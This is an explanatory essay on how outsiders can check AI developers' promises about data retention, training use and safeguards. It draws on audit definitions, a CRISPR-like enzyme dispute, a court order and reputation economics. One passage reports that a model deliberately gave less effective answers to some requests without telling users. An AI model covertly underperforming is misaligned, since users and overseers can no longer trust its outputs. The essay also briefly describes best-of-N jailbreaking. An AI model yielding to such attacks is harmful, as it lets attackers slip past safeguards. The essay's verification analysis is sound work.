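# Checking what AI developers say about safety and data: independent verification and the limits of reputation

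## AI services that outsiders cannot inspect

Companies that build large AI models promise that they keep customers' data private and delete it on time, and that their models are safe to use. Independent verification means finding out whether such promises are true without taking the company's word for it. This is hard mainly because most of the leading systems are closed AI services, which customers use over the internet while the company running them keeps the code, logs, training data and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A hospital can download the weights of an open model, run it on its own machines and keep its patients' notes in the building. If it subscribes to a closed service instead, it sends the notes out and then depends largely on what the developer (the company that built the model and usually runs the service) chooses to tell it.

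### The path of one message

Take a doctor who pastes a consultation note, patient's name included, into a chatbot and asks for a summary.

The doctor types into an application, which may be the developer's own, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, or another company's product built on one of their models. The screen shows the note, the answer, the chat history and a few settings. Without the doctor seeing it, the application can also add its own instructions, fetch documents to go with the note, or send parts of the note to outside tools. OpenAI warns users of its API (which other companies' software uses to call its models) that anything sent to a third party's tool server falls under that third party's retention policy. Deletion may also happen somewhere other than where the doctor typed. People who use Claude inside the workplace chat program Slack must disconnect their Claude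 account from Slack to erase all their past conversations from Anthropic's systems, according to Anthropic's *Data retention policy* for that product.

Prompts often pass through other companies' systems on the way to a model. A prompt is encrypted in transit but must be decrypted before the model can process it. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt requests sent to its regional American and European addresses. Many businesses also reach a model through a cloud host such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose rules also apply. Microsoft may store prompts sent to the OpenAI models it hosts and have people review them for abuse, though customers with highly sensitive data can ask for modified monitoring.

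A developer's rules can also apply when another company hosts its models. Anthropic applies its policies for a group of models that includes Claude Mythos 5 wherever those models are offered, including on third-party clouds. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 and the related model Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS told customers that once they opted into data retention, their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary", according to an announcement reproduced by Hacker Neus. A hospital knows which host it signed with and which region it selected, but it cannot see the machines or who has access to them.

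The doctor sees a model's name in a menu and an answer, and can tell little from the name about which model actually ran. A service can route requests among several models or change its hidden instructions overnight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that professional testers have encountered providers substituting weaker or compressed models at busy times without notice, and had only limited means of detecting it. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI's servers may also hold an encrypted numerical form of the prompt for up to 24 hours. Whether that counts as keeping the note depends on how "keeping" is defined, which the doctor has probably never had to consider.

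Safety filters surround the model. Some are classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. The doctor notices a filter only when it blocks something. An innocent note about an overdose or a stabbing could score high. If a classifier flags a conversation as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the conversation for up to two years and the score for up to seven, including for business customers.

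By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of most API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. These logs may contain the prompt, the response and the classifiers' output. Customers who apply and are approved can have their content left out of the logs, an arrangement the industry calls zero data retention.

OpenAI saves chats in ChatGPT's business products until the user deletes them, although the owner of an enterprise workspace can set a time limit of 90 days or more. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat deleted by a consumer user disappears from the history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days. The doctor can see the chat leave the history, but nobody outside Anthropic can see it leave back-end storage. A hospital's administrators can see somewhat more if they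 use OpenAI's business products, which include audit logs and a usage dashboard according to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, but OpenAI generates both.

People may also read the doctor's note, and nothing on the doctor's screen would show that they had. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that its personnel cannot review their content. A footnote makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. This exception could matter to a clinic that photographs children's injuries. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice to a particular customer, to keep and read flagged content when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

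Finally, the developer may train on the text, using it to adjust the weights of a current or future model. Whether it may do so depends largely on the kind of account. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. For personal Claude accounts, the clause of Anthropic's privacy policy that ConductAtlas reproduces allows training on conversations unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, it allows Anthropic to use conversations that its safety review flags or that the user reports through the feedback buttons. So a doctor who opts out and then clicks thumbs-down on a bad summary may still have made the patient's note available for training, and cannot inspect the training data to check.

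### Two families of promise

Promises about this path are mostly data-handling claims, which describe who sees customers' data, how long the company keeps it, and whether the company trains on it. For example, OpenAI tells its business customers, "We do not train our models on your data by default," and Anthropic sets a 30-day deadline for erasing deleted chats.

A safety claim is a statement about what a model can or will do, or about the safeguards and procedures around it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that a new system, Private Safety Processing, is designed to identify misuse that is visible only across several interactions. Anthropic described its counterpart, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as "state-of-the-art at preventing adversarial use", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

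Claims about data deletion and claims about safeguards call for different evidence. Talking to Claude cannot establish whether Anthropic erased a particular chat, because any deletion would take place on machines that Anthropic controls. Outsiders can partly test how well a safeguard stops attackers by sending some of the enormous range of possible messages and observing the responses.

Promises about safety and data can also conflict, because a company that looks for misuse has to examine messages. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers on its new models for at least 30 days, to detect patterns of misuse that a single exchange would not reveal. The rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement less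 than three months after the launch, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Anthropic's replacement keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's system offers a similar arrangement. Anthropic said in the same sentence that its version gives customers "complete privacy" and made the claim about adversarial use. A buyer has to check the two claims separately, because proof that the data stays in the customer's storage would not show how many attackers get through. The episode also shows that promises can lapse quickly, since a hospital that checked its zero-retention terms in May could have found them void for the newest models in June.

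### What counts as checking

*Frontier AI Auditing* supplies most of the vocabulary for this work. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that he cofounded AVERI, a non-profit, to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI effective and universal. Several coauthors work for organisations that test AI models. They have an interest in the demand for audits, which is relevant to their arguments for more auditing, but their definitions are useful regardless.

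Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. In the doctor's case, finding out whether the note left back-end storage within 30 days would be verification. Feeding the chatbot a thousand invented notes and counting the summaries that get a dose wrong would be evaluation, and the count could be used for verification only if the developer had made a claim to compare it with. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside work on frontier AI consists mostly of measuring, partly because companies have rarely made claims specific enough to verify.

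An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, done to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues propose audits graded by "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence each can support. In these audits, the examiner must also be a third party and have deep, secure access to non-public information. A researcher's tests of a chatbot through its public interface may be excellent work, but they are not an audit in this sense.

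Who does the checking matters as much as what they do, but the terms for the different kinds of examiner are less settled. In first-party checking, the developer examines itself. Brundage and colleagues count even a semi-independent internal audit department as too close to the company to give credible assurance. In ordinary commercial auditing, the second party is a customer inspecting its own supplier, and the third party is an examiner who is neither customer nor supplier. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, instead call any contractor to the company a second party and keep "third party" for examiners who have no contract with it, such as journalists and academics.

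The disagreement is about whether an auditor paid by the developer counts as a third party. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for an audit of its product, several of its employees coauthored the resulting paper, and the company marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Many researchers in the field signed an open letter criticising that description. The label was wrong under the definition that Costanza-Chock and colleagues use. Brundage and colleagues would count a paid auditor as a third party if strong safeguards protected its independence, though they want the field to move towards other ways of paying. Their usage is more practical for closed services, because an examiner who has no agreement with the developer will seldom get to see the logs. But it also means that readers can't tell from the words "third party" who paid for a report.

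### Why publishing more would not settle it

Brundage and colleagues support more disclosure than companies now make, but they argue that public transparency alone is not enough to check developers' claims. Some of the relevant detail is rightly confidential. A full description of how a filter detects attempts to build a weapon would help people get around the filter, and a developer that published its model's weights would no longer have a closed service. Disclosure is even harder for data, because the storage records that might prove that one hospital's notes were deleted could contain other hospitals' notes.

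Much of the detail also takes an expert to interpret. If a developer reports that its model refused 98 percent of dangerous requests in a test, a reader would need to know who wrote the requests, how hard the testers tried to disguise them, whether the tested version is the one on sale, and whether the company left out less flattering results. Most customers could not work this out even with access to the company's files.

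A company with something to hide can use confidentiality as an excuse, and Brundage and colleagues think legitimate secrecy accounts for far less than all of what companies leave unpublished. They propose a remedy from financial auditing, in which an independent examiner reads the sensitive material and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can use.

Customers cannot keep an AI developer honest simply by using its product. When buyers can recognise bad quality after use, they leave and warn others, which gives the seller a reason to protect its reputation. But a hospital whose supplier secretly kept its notes gets the same summaries as one whose supplier deleted them, so it sees nothing to complain about. Brundage and colleagues warn that in such a market careful developers pay for their precautions while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost.

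Someone who has to rely on a developer's promise can first restate it as specific claims that could be proved false, then judge how strongly the developer's reputation supports each one. They can then test the service from outside, which they can start without permission, and read any certificates and audit reports on data handling that the developer can produce. Where those leave a gap, secure hardware and cryptography can sometimes provide technical proof, and for safety claims, an audit inside the company may cover what outside tests miss. The value of any audit depends on whether the auditor is reliable. The last step is to look to laws and contracts for redress if a claim proves false. A hospital choosing a service for its patients' records will need most of these steps and will still have to decide how much to take on trust.

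## Breaking a promise into claims that can be checked

Nobody could check the promise "We do not train on your data" without knowing which data the developer means, from which accounts, for which models and dates, and with what exceptions. Without these details, a hospital could pay for a thorough audit of its official workspace and never learn that half its doctors use personal accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic answer most of these questions in their published terms, but they spread the answers over many pages.

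### Taking apart "we do not train on your data"

By default, OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or the API, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*, but it does train on data from Free, Plus and Pro accounts in a personal workspace. A doctor who pays for Plus and uses it at work gets the personal default, regardless of any agreement the hospital has signed. Anthropic makes a similar distinction. Its programming tool, Claude Code, follows the terms of the account the user signs in with, so the same program on the same laptop could fall under either set of terms.

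Anthropic also describes its default for personal accounts in two ways. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) states that the company trains on chats if the user chooses to allow it, while the privacy-policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces allows training "unless you opt out". Both descriptions could fit a setting that every new user has to confirm, but someone who has never opened the settings page would want to know which one applies.

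"Data" can mean the prompt, the answer, an uploaded file, a document fetched from another service, or something the developer derived from these. When Anthropic uses a chat for training, it leaves out raw material that Claude fetched from a connected service such as Google Drive, but includes anything the user copied into the chat. Anthropic would therefore include a discharge letter stored in Drive if the user had pasted its text into the chat.

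It is less clear whether a promise not to train on user data covers summaries of conversations. Anthropic has a research tool called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers fixed questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The answers may contain none of the user's own words. The tool exists for research, but if a developer trained on similar material, it might not break a promise that covers only "inputs and outputs".

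It also matters which models the promise covers. Anthropic may use flagged personal conversations to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage rules. It could therefore train a misuse detector on a doctor's flagged chat without training Claude on it.

Dates also matter, because OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations. In its policy on personal data in training, Anthropic reserves the right to reuse the same material for newer versions of its models, and says it decides how long to keep that material based partly on how long the models trained on it stay in service. A chat that entered the training data before the doctor opted out could help to train a model released years later.

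Business customers also need to check for exceptions. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* rules out training by default, but clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button lets Anthropic store the entire conversation for up to five years and train on it. Anthropic first removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs, but this would not remove a patient's name from the text. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can turn the buttons off, which is probably the right choice for a hospital.

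Other exceptions depend on an administrator's decision. A business that joins Anthropic's Development Partner Program agrees to let Anthropic train on its data, and the owner of an OpenAI API account can choose to share evaluation and fine-tuning data from some or all projects. The employee who types the prompt may not know about either decision.

Finally, a promise not to train on data does not cover who may read it. A contractor could read a consultation note even if no model is trained on it. OpenAI lets authorised staff see content from personal accounts for several reasons, including user support, legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improving its models. It logs this access and advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Anthropic's training policy also lets it disclose personal data to affiliates, service providers and business partners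 for purposes that include research and auditing.

A hospital using Claude Enterprise might arrive at a claim like this: "During 2027, no prompt, answer, uploaded file or derived summary from our workspace entered the data used to train any Anthropic model, including misuse detectors." The hospital would add that it has disabled feedback and joined no partner programme. Finding one of the workspace's 2027 chats in a training set would prove the claim false. Anthropic might refuse to make so broad a claim, but the hospital would then at least know which part to ask about.

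### Why each part is hard to check

Even the narrow version is a claim that something never happened. One counterexample would refute it, but confirming it requires accounting for every copy of the data and every training run, including small safety models and abandoned experiments. Outsiders can plant a canary (a unique random text) and see whether a model later repeats it, but if the model doesn't repeat it, that proves little.

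A search of the training data would easily miss a paraphrase or summary of the business logs. It can allow for the changes Anthropic makes before the first stage of training, when it removes some repeated passages and converts text into tokens, the short chunks that models process. An auditor would probably do better to trace how data can reach training, by checking which stores feed it, who can add a new one, and whether anything connects those stores to the business logs. The auditor would still have to inspect the developer's private systems and rely on the developer to reveal all the routes.

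The arrangement can also change while someone is checking it. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its newest models took effect on June 9, 2026. On September 1, the company offered some customers temporary zero retention until they could store the data themselves (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). By November 23, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). So a hospital could have had three different arrangements in under six months.

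According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30-day retention is still the default for covered models, and Anthropic can modify or withdraw the temporary zero-retention option. ConductAtlas recorded a revision of Anthropic's privacy policy effective July 8. An auditor who finished in May would have examined an earlier privacy policy and none of the six models that the retention rule now covers.

Several companies may hold the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, retained data stays in AWS when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but Anthropic holds it when the customer uses the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS. A hospital that asks the wrong company for deletion records might be told, truthfully, that the company has none. Each company can vouch only for its own machines, so someone also has to check the handovers between companies.

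The evidence is often confidential or personal, so an auditor who searches a training set for one hospital's notes may see other people's conversations. Deletion is especially hard to verify because a developer that has properly erased a note can no longer show it to the auditor. The developer can keep a log of deletions, but the auditor then has to establish that the log is complete and that no second copy existed.

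### A claim that a safeguard covers all traffic

Safety claims can be broken down in much the same way. Anthropic says that its "real-time safety classifiers" and enforcement systems "continue to apply to all traffic", including traffic from customers with the temporary zero-retention option. Someone checking this would have to ask which classifiers Anthropic means. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. The claim could be true of both even if their classifiers are quite different.

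"Apply" is vague too. A classifier might block a request or only score it for later review. If the classifier fails during an outage, the service might stop answering or carry on without it. "All traffic" should cover every cloud host, and presumably the text that tools feed back to the model, but a checker would want the developer to confirm that in writing.

Anthropic justifies keeping prompts by citing attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A customer with zero retention keeps the real-time classifiers but presumably loses much of the protection against such attacks until the new storage system is in place. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to avoid this trade-off with a system that sends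 the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text.

Outside testing can show that a dangerous request got through, but this would not disprove a claim that the classifier ran, because it may have run and misjudged the request. To check the claim, an auditor could compare the number of requests each route received with the number of scores the classifier recorded, then send test messages through each route to see whether they appear in both counts.

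Users may not notice when a safeguard acts. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its system card (the technical document published with a model) described a restriction on requests about developing frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable would still answer such requests, but deliberately less effectively, and that the restriction was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. At that rate, a tester would need to sample about 10,000 ordinary requests at random for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected request, and would then have to recognise the weakened answer.

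After an outcry, Anthropic told WIRED that it would make the restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). People knew to complain because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction. A customer probably could not have worked out from the answers alone that it existed.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system

In September 2026, people argued publicly about the exact meaning of a no-training claim. Anthropic had announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had made a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Roughly 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found a long array of repeats beside a known enzyme, in viruses that infect bacteria. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic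 called the new system ART, but nobody yet knows what it does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times article. The team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing its results. It regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that "this information was used to train future versions of the models", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

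Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work, and said he could not show that it had. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system," that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts," and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* gives all three claims in Turkish, with "user input" in place of "user transcripts." The difference could matter because a thumbs-down with a comment is input but perhaps not a transcript. But a translation is weak evidence of what Anthropic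 meant, so it is better to examine the English wording.

The first part does not contradict Mestre, whose work was unpublished. The second is surprisingly broad. Anthropic's training policy lists user inputs and outputs among its sources of training data, where users opted in, gave feedback or triggered a safety flag, and its help page for personal accounts says that it "will use" chats in these cases. Permission to train on chats does not show that any particular model learned from them. But a claim that no version of Claude has ever trained on any user's conversation would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own terms. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search, or only the Copenhagen team's chats, or it may not count feedback and flagged conversations as "user transcripts". An auditor would need to know which of these claims to test.

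The type of account the team used also matters. Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses on what Recul calls a private Claude account. If this was a personal plan, the training setting, any feedback clicks and any safety flags would all affect what Anthropic was allowed to do with this material. A biology filter might flag research on viruses even if the work was harmless.

The third part covers one team's access and says nothing about the rest of the company. Anthropic's announcement describes "a single team working on everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments". An examiner would have to find out whether "our molecular biology team" includes the people who prepare that training, and whether their permissions were the same a year earlier. Settling the dispute would take roughly the following:

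- An inventory of everything used to train the model that ran the search, including feedback, flagged conversations and derived summaries, and a search of it for the team's chats. The team's private nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", would be a useful search term.
- Records of the team's accounts, showing which plans they were on, how the training setting stood on each date, and whether anyone gave feedback or triggered a flag.
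- Logs of who opened the team's chats, and the permission history of everyone who worked on the biology project.
- Dated chats and drafts from Copenhagen, so that an independent biologist could establish what the team had told Claude, and when, and compare it with ART.
- The opening prompt and the full transcripts of the search, which bear on how much direction people gave.

Anthropic has described some evidence of the last kind. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. They attribute this to signals inside the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it more believable that Claude could have spotted the array without reading about it first. It does not show what was in the training data, because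 a model could have read a description of the pattern and still recognised it in the sequence.

Conversely, if an examiner found the team's chats in the training data, Anthropic's statement would be false on most readings, but the chats might still have played no part in the discovery. To test this, one could rerun the search with an older model, trained before the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If it found the array, the chats were not necessary. A failure would be ambiguous, since the older model might be less capable.

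Anthropic holds most of this evidence, and some of the rest is unpublished research that the Copenhagen team may be reluctant to share. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that Mestre said he was stopping all use of Claude despite Anthropic's denial. That seems reasonable for a scientist with unpublished results, even if the denial is true, because he cannot confirm it.

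### The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A deletion claim can also fail for reasons outside the developer's control. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. News publishers in the case argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence, for instance of people using ChatGPT to get around paywalls. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

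OpenAI told customers that the order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with such an agreement, under which OpenAI stored nothing. The order covered some customers whose data OpenAI did not use for training by default. A clinic on ChatGPT Team (since renamed ChatGPT Business) had the same no-training default as a hospital on Enterprise, but OpenAI had to keep the clinic's deleted chats and not the hospital's.

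OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, after about four and a half months, and the company resumed deleting chats within 30 days. It still held a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which it said only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. The sample came from December 2022 to November 2024, so the preservation order was not the reason these chats still existed. But the ruling shows that a developer may have to give opposing lawyers any conversation it still holds.

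None of this required OpenAI to train on anything, and its terms had allowed for legal exceptions to deletion. But a Plus user who deleted a chat in June 2025 would have seen it disappear from the screen just as a chat deleted in April did. A hospital checking a deletion claim should therefore ask about legal holds as well as the normal deletion schedule, and check whether its contract requires the developer to disclose new holds.

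### Claims, hidden facts and evidence

The table lists claims of the kinds discussed above. For each claim, it gives one fact that outsiders cannot see and the evidence that could help check it.

| Claim | Hidden fact | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not train on business data by default" | Whether any route leads from business logs to the training data of any model | An auditor's inspection of those routes and of training-data inventories; a canary that resurfaces would count against the claim |
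| "You can opt out of training" | Whether the setting reaches every copy, and from what date | Test accounts with the setting on and off, which an auditor traces through the developer's systems |
| "We delete chats within 30 days" | Backups, flagged copies and legal holds | Deletion logs, an auditor's attempts to recover test chats, and disclosure of court orders |
| "We retain nothing" | Whether any server, including a cloud host's, writes the prompt to storage | Inspection of storage settings at each company; a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running |
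| "No staff can read your chats by default" | Who has permission, and who has used it | Access logs that reviewers cannot alter, compared with staff permissions |
| "Claude was not trained on any user transcripts" | What went into each version of Claude, and what counts as a transcript | A precise statement from Anthropic, then a search of the full training inventory for that version |
| "Our biology team has no access" | Who belongs to the team, and what its members could open in the past | Permission histories and access logs for the accounts in question |
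| "Safety classifiers apply to all traffic" | Whether some requests bypass them, and what happens when they fail | Counts of requests and scores for each route, with an auditor's own test messages among them |

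## How much a good reputation is worth as evidence

Most of the evidence about data handling and safeguards is on the developer's own machines, so most customers rely on the developer's reputation. A hospital manager might reason that a company with thousands of business customers would be foolish to lie to them about patient records. Economists have studied this argument for decades, and it works well for many products but much less well for a promise to delete a chat.

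### Future profit as a bond

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assumed that managers care only about wealth and "place no value on honesty per se", so their argument doesn't depend on anyone's good character. In their model, buyers can't tell before they pay whether a product is better than the minimum quality. A seller can therefore charge the high-quality price for a poor product, but by the next period every buyer knows and won't pay that seller the high price again.

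The seller weighs the one-time gain from cheating against the future profit it would earn by staying honest. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the seller has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. Buyers can therefore be better off paying somewhat more than cost, because the seller would then lose the extra profit by cheating. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an extra $100 million a year forever is worth $2 billion today, so a seller with that income would risk losing $2 billion if it cheated.

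A company has more to lose from a damaged reputation when it has spent money it can't recover elsewhere, such as on advertising. By this logic, an AI developer's brand is a better guarantee of its honesty than its data centres, which it could rent to another company.

Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) explains the extra profit that trusted sellers earn as a return on their early losses. A new seller has to offer good products below cost until buyers learn to trust it. This is a reason to trust an established developer more than a start-up with identical terms of service, since the start-up has less to lose.

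Klein and Leffler assume that buyers always find out. If exposure is only a possibility, a deliberate breach does not pay when

p × V > g

where p is the chance that the breach becomes known, V is the value of the future business the developer would then lose, and g is what it gains from the breach.

Suppose that secretly training on business customers' chats would be worth $50 million to a developer, and that exposure would cost it $2 billion. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, the expected loss is $100 million, which is more than the gain. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is only $20 million, and the developer can expect to profit. The break-even point is $50 million divided by $2 billion, or 2.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and a customer such as a hospital has no way to work out the real ones. But a company that would lose $2 billion if exposed can still expect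 to profit from cheating if the chance of exposure is low enough.

V may also be smaller than it looks. Customers who have built their software around one model can't switch in a week, and some won't care. If exposure drove away only a tenth of the business in this example, V would be $200 million and p would have to exceed 25 percent. But V can also be the value of the whole company, as it was for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and lawsuits over misleading claims can add to the loss.

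Time somewhat strengthens the case for relying on reputation. If an old breach has a 1 percent chance of being discovered each year, the cumulative chance passes 2.5 percent in the third year and approaches 10 percent after ten. However, the developer also keeps making money from a breach that continues, and the executive who approved it may have left long before anyone finds out.

### Promises whose breach the buyer never sees

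George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers of used cars offer a price that suits an average car, owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Brundage and colleagues warned that careful AI developers face the same problem if customers can't tell them from careless ones.

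The buyer of a bad car discovers the problem by driving it, but some qualities can't be judged even after using the product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni call these credence qualities in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so can't tell whether the operation was necessary. The deletion of a chat is also a credence quality by this definition, because the user can't tell whether it happened.

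This undermines Klein and Leffler's assumption that all buyers learn of the cheating by the next period. Their examples are qualities buyers notice in use, such as the taste of a hamburger or the noise of an appliance's motor. They acknowledge that if buyers communicate imperfectly or forget, cheating becomes more profitable and the price premium has to rise. For a well-hidden breach, the necessary premium could be absurdly high. If p were 0.1 percent, a $50 million gain would require a bond of more than $50 billion.

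Some broken promises in a contract are much more likely to be discovered than others. A developer that overcharged a hospital would probably hear about it within a month, and one whose service went down would hear within minutes. But if the developer kept notes it had promised to delete, the hospital would learn of it only through something like a leak, a lawsuit or an employee who talked. So a developer's good reputation is strong evidence that its invoices will be correct, but much weaker evidence that it has deleted the notes.

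Better-informed customers can partly protect the others. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends the reputation model to a market in which a few buyers can observe quality, and finds that sellers may keep quality high to avoid losing those buyers. Something similar happens if every buyer spots flaws some of the time. A small clinic could therefore benefit if a large bank with a suspicious security department uses the same service.

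But this applies only if the bank and the clinic get the same service, and with AI they often don't. The bank may have zero data retention, and its inspectors could be satisfied with that without learning anything about the ChatGPT Plus account a doctor uses at the clinic.

### Practical arguments on both sides

The best practical argument for relying on reputation is that checking is difficult and carries risks. An audit can take months, and an auditor who opens the logs becomes one more person who could leak them. A clinic with two doctors can't commission an audit of OpenAI. These problems are smaller when a single audit serves thousands of customers and the auditor does much of the work with test accounts instead of real patients' notes. For a low-stakes task, such as drafting a staff rota with no patient data in it, the clinic should probably rely on the developer's reputation.

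Reputation also pools information. A customer doesn't have to investigate a developer if journalists, researchers and former employees already are. A large, deliberate breach would be hard to keep quiet because engineers would have to build a route from the business logs to the training data, others would have to maintain it, and some of them would eventually leave for competitors. For a breach of that size, p may well be above 1 percent.

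This depends on employees being free to talk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. Also, only a few people need to keep quiet to hide a small breach. For example, one employee with the right permissions could read a celebrity's chats without telling anybody.

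A company can also keep every promise it has made and then change its terms. The inequality covers secret breaches, but a change of terms is usually public, so customers can respond. When customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its newest models, the company dropped the requirement in less than three months, which is roughly what we would expect from the reputation argument. But leaving a service doesn't retrieve the data it already holds. If another company bought the developer, it might acquire the stored chats along with the reputation, and a buyer that planned to close the product would have little future business to protect.

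People may also trust a company for one thing because it is known for another. A hospital might take Anthropic's reputation for work on catastrophic risks as a sign that it deletes chats carefully. That reputation is some evidence, since a cautious culture could spread between departments. But designing a test for dangerous biological knowledge and finding every backup of a chat are different jobs, and a company can be good at one and mediocre at the other.

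Finally, the inequality applies only when someone weighs a gain against a loss, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes. A developer with a valuable name has good reason to spend money on preventing errors, which is a valid argument for choosing it over an obscure competitor. But it has the most reason to prevent errors that customers would notice, so a misconfigured setting that nobody outside the company can see may last for months, even if the staff are conscientious.

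### Three scorecards

Several groups have compared what developers promise with what they can show. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight pledges they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each one. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

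The average score was about 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. Most of the pledges didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking partly because many of them make no audio or images to watermark. On privacy, the researchers checked only whether a company takes steps to advance it, and they gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other behaviour contradicted them, so a hospital could learn almost nothing about data deletion from that score.

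The results give reputation some support. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the best-known developers, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. But the results also fit the worry about unseen qualities. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which customers shop for, and Wang and colleagues attribute this reporting to market forces. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which customers rarely ask about.

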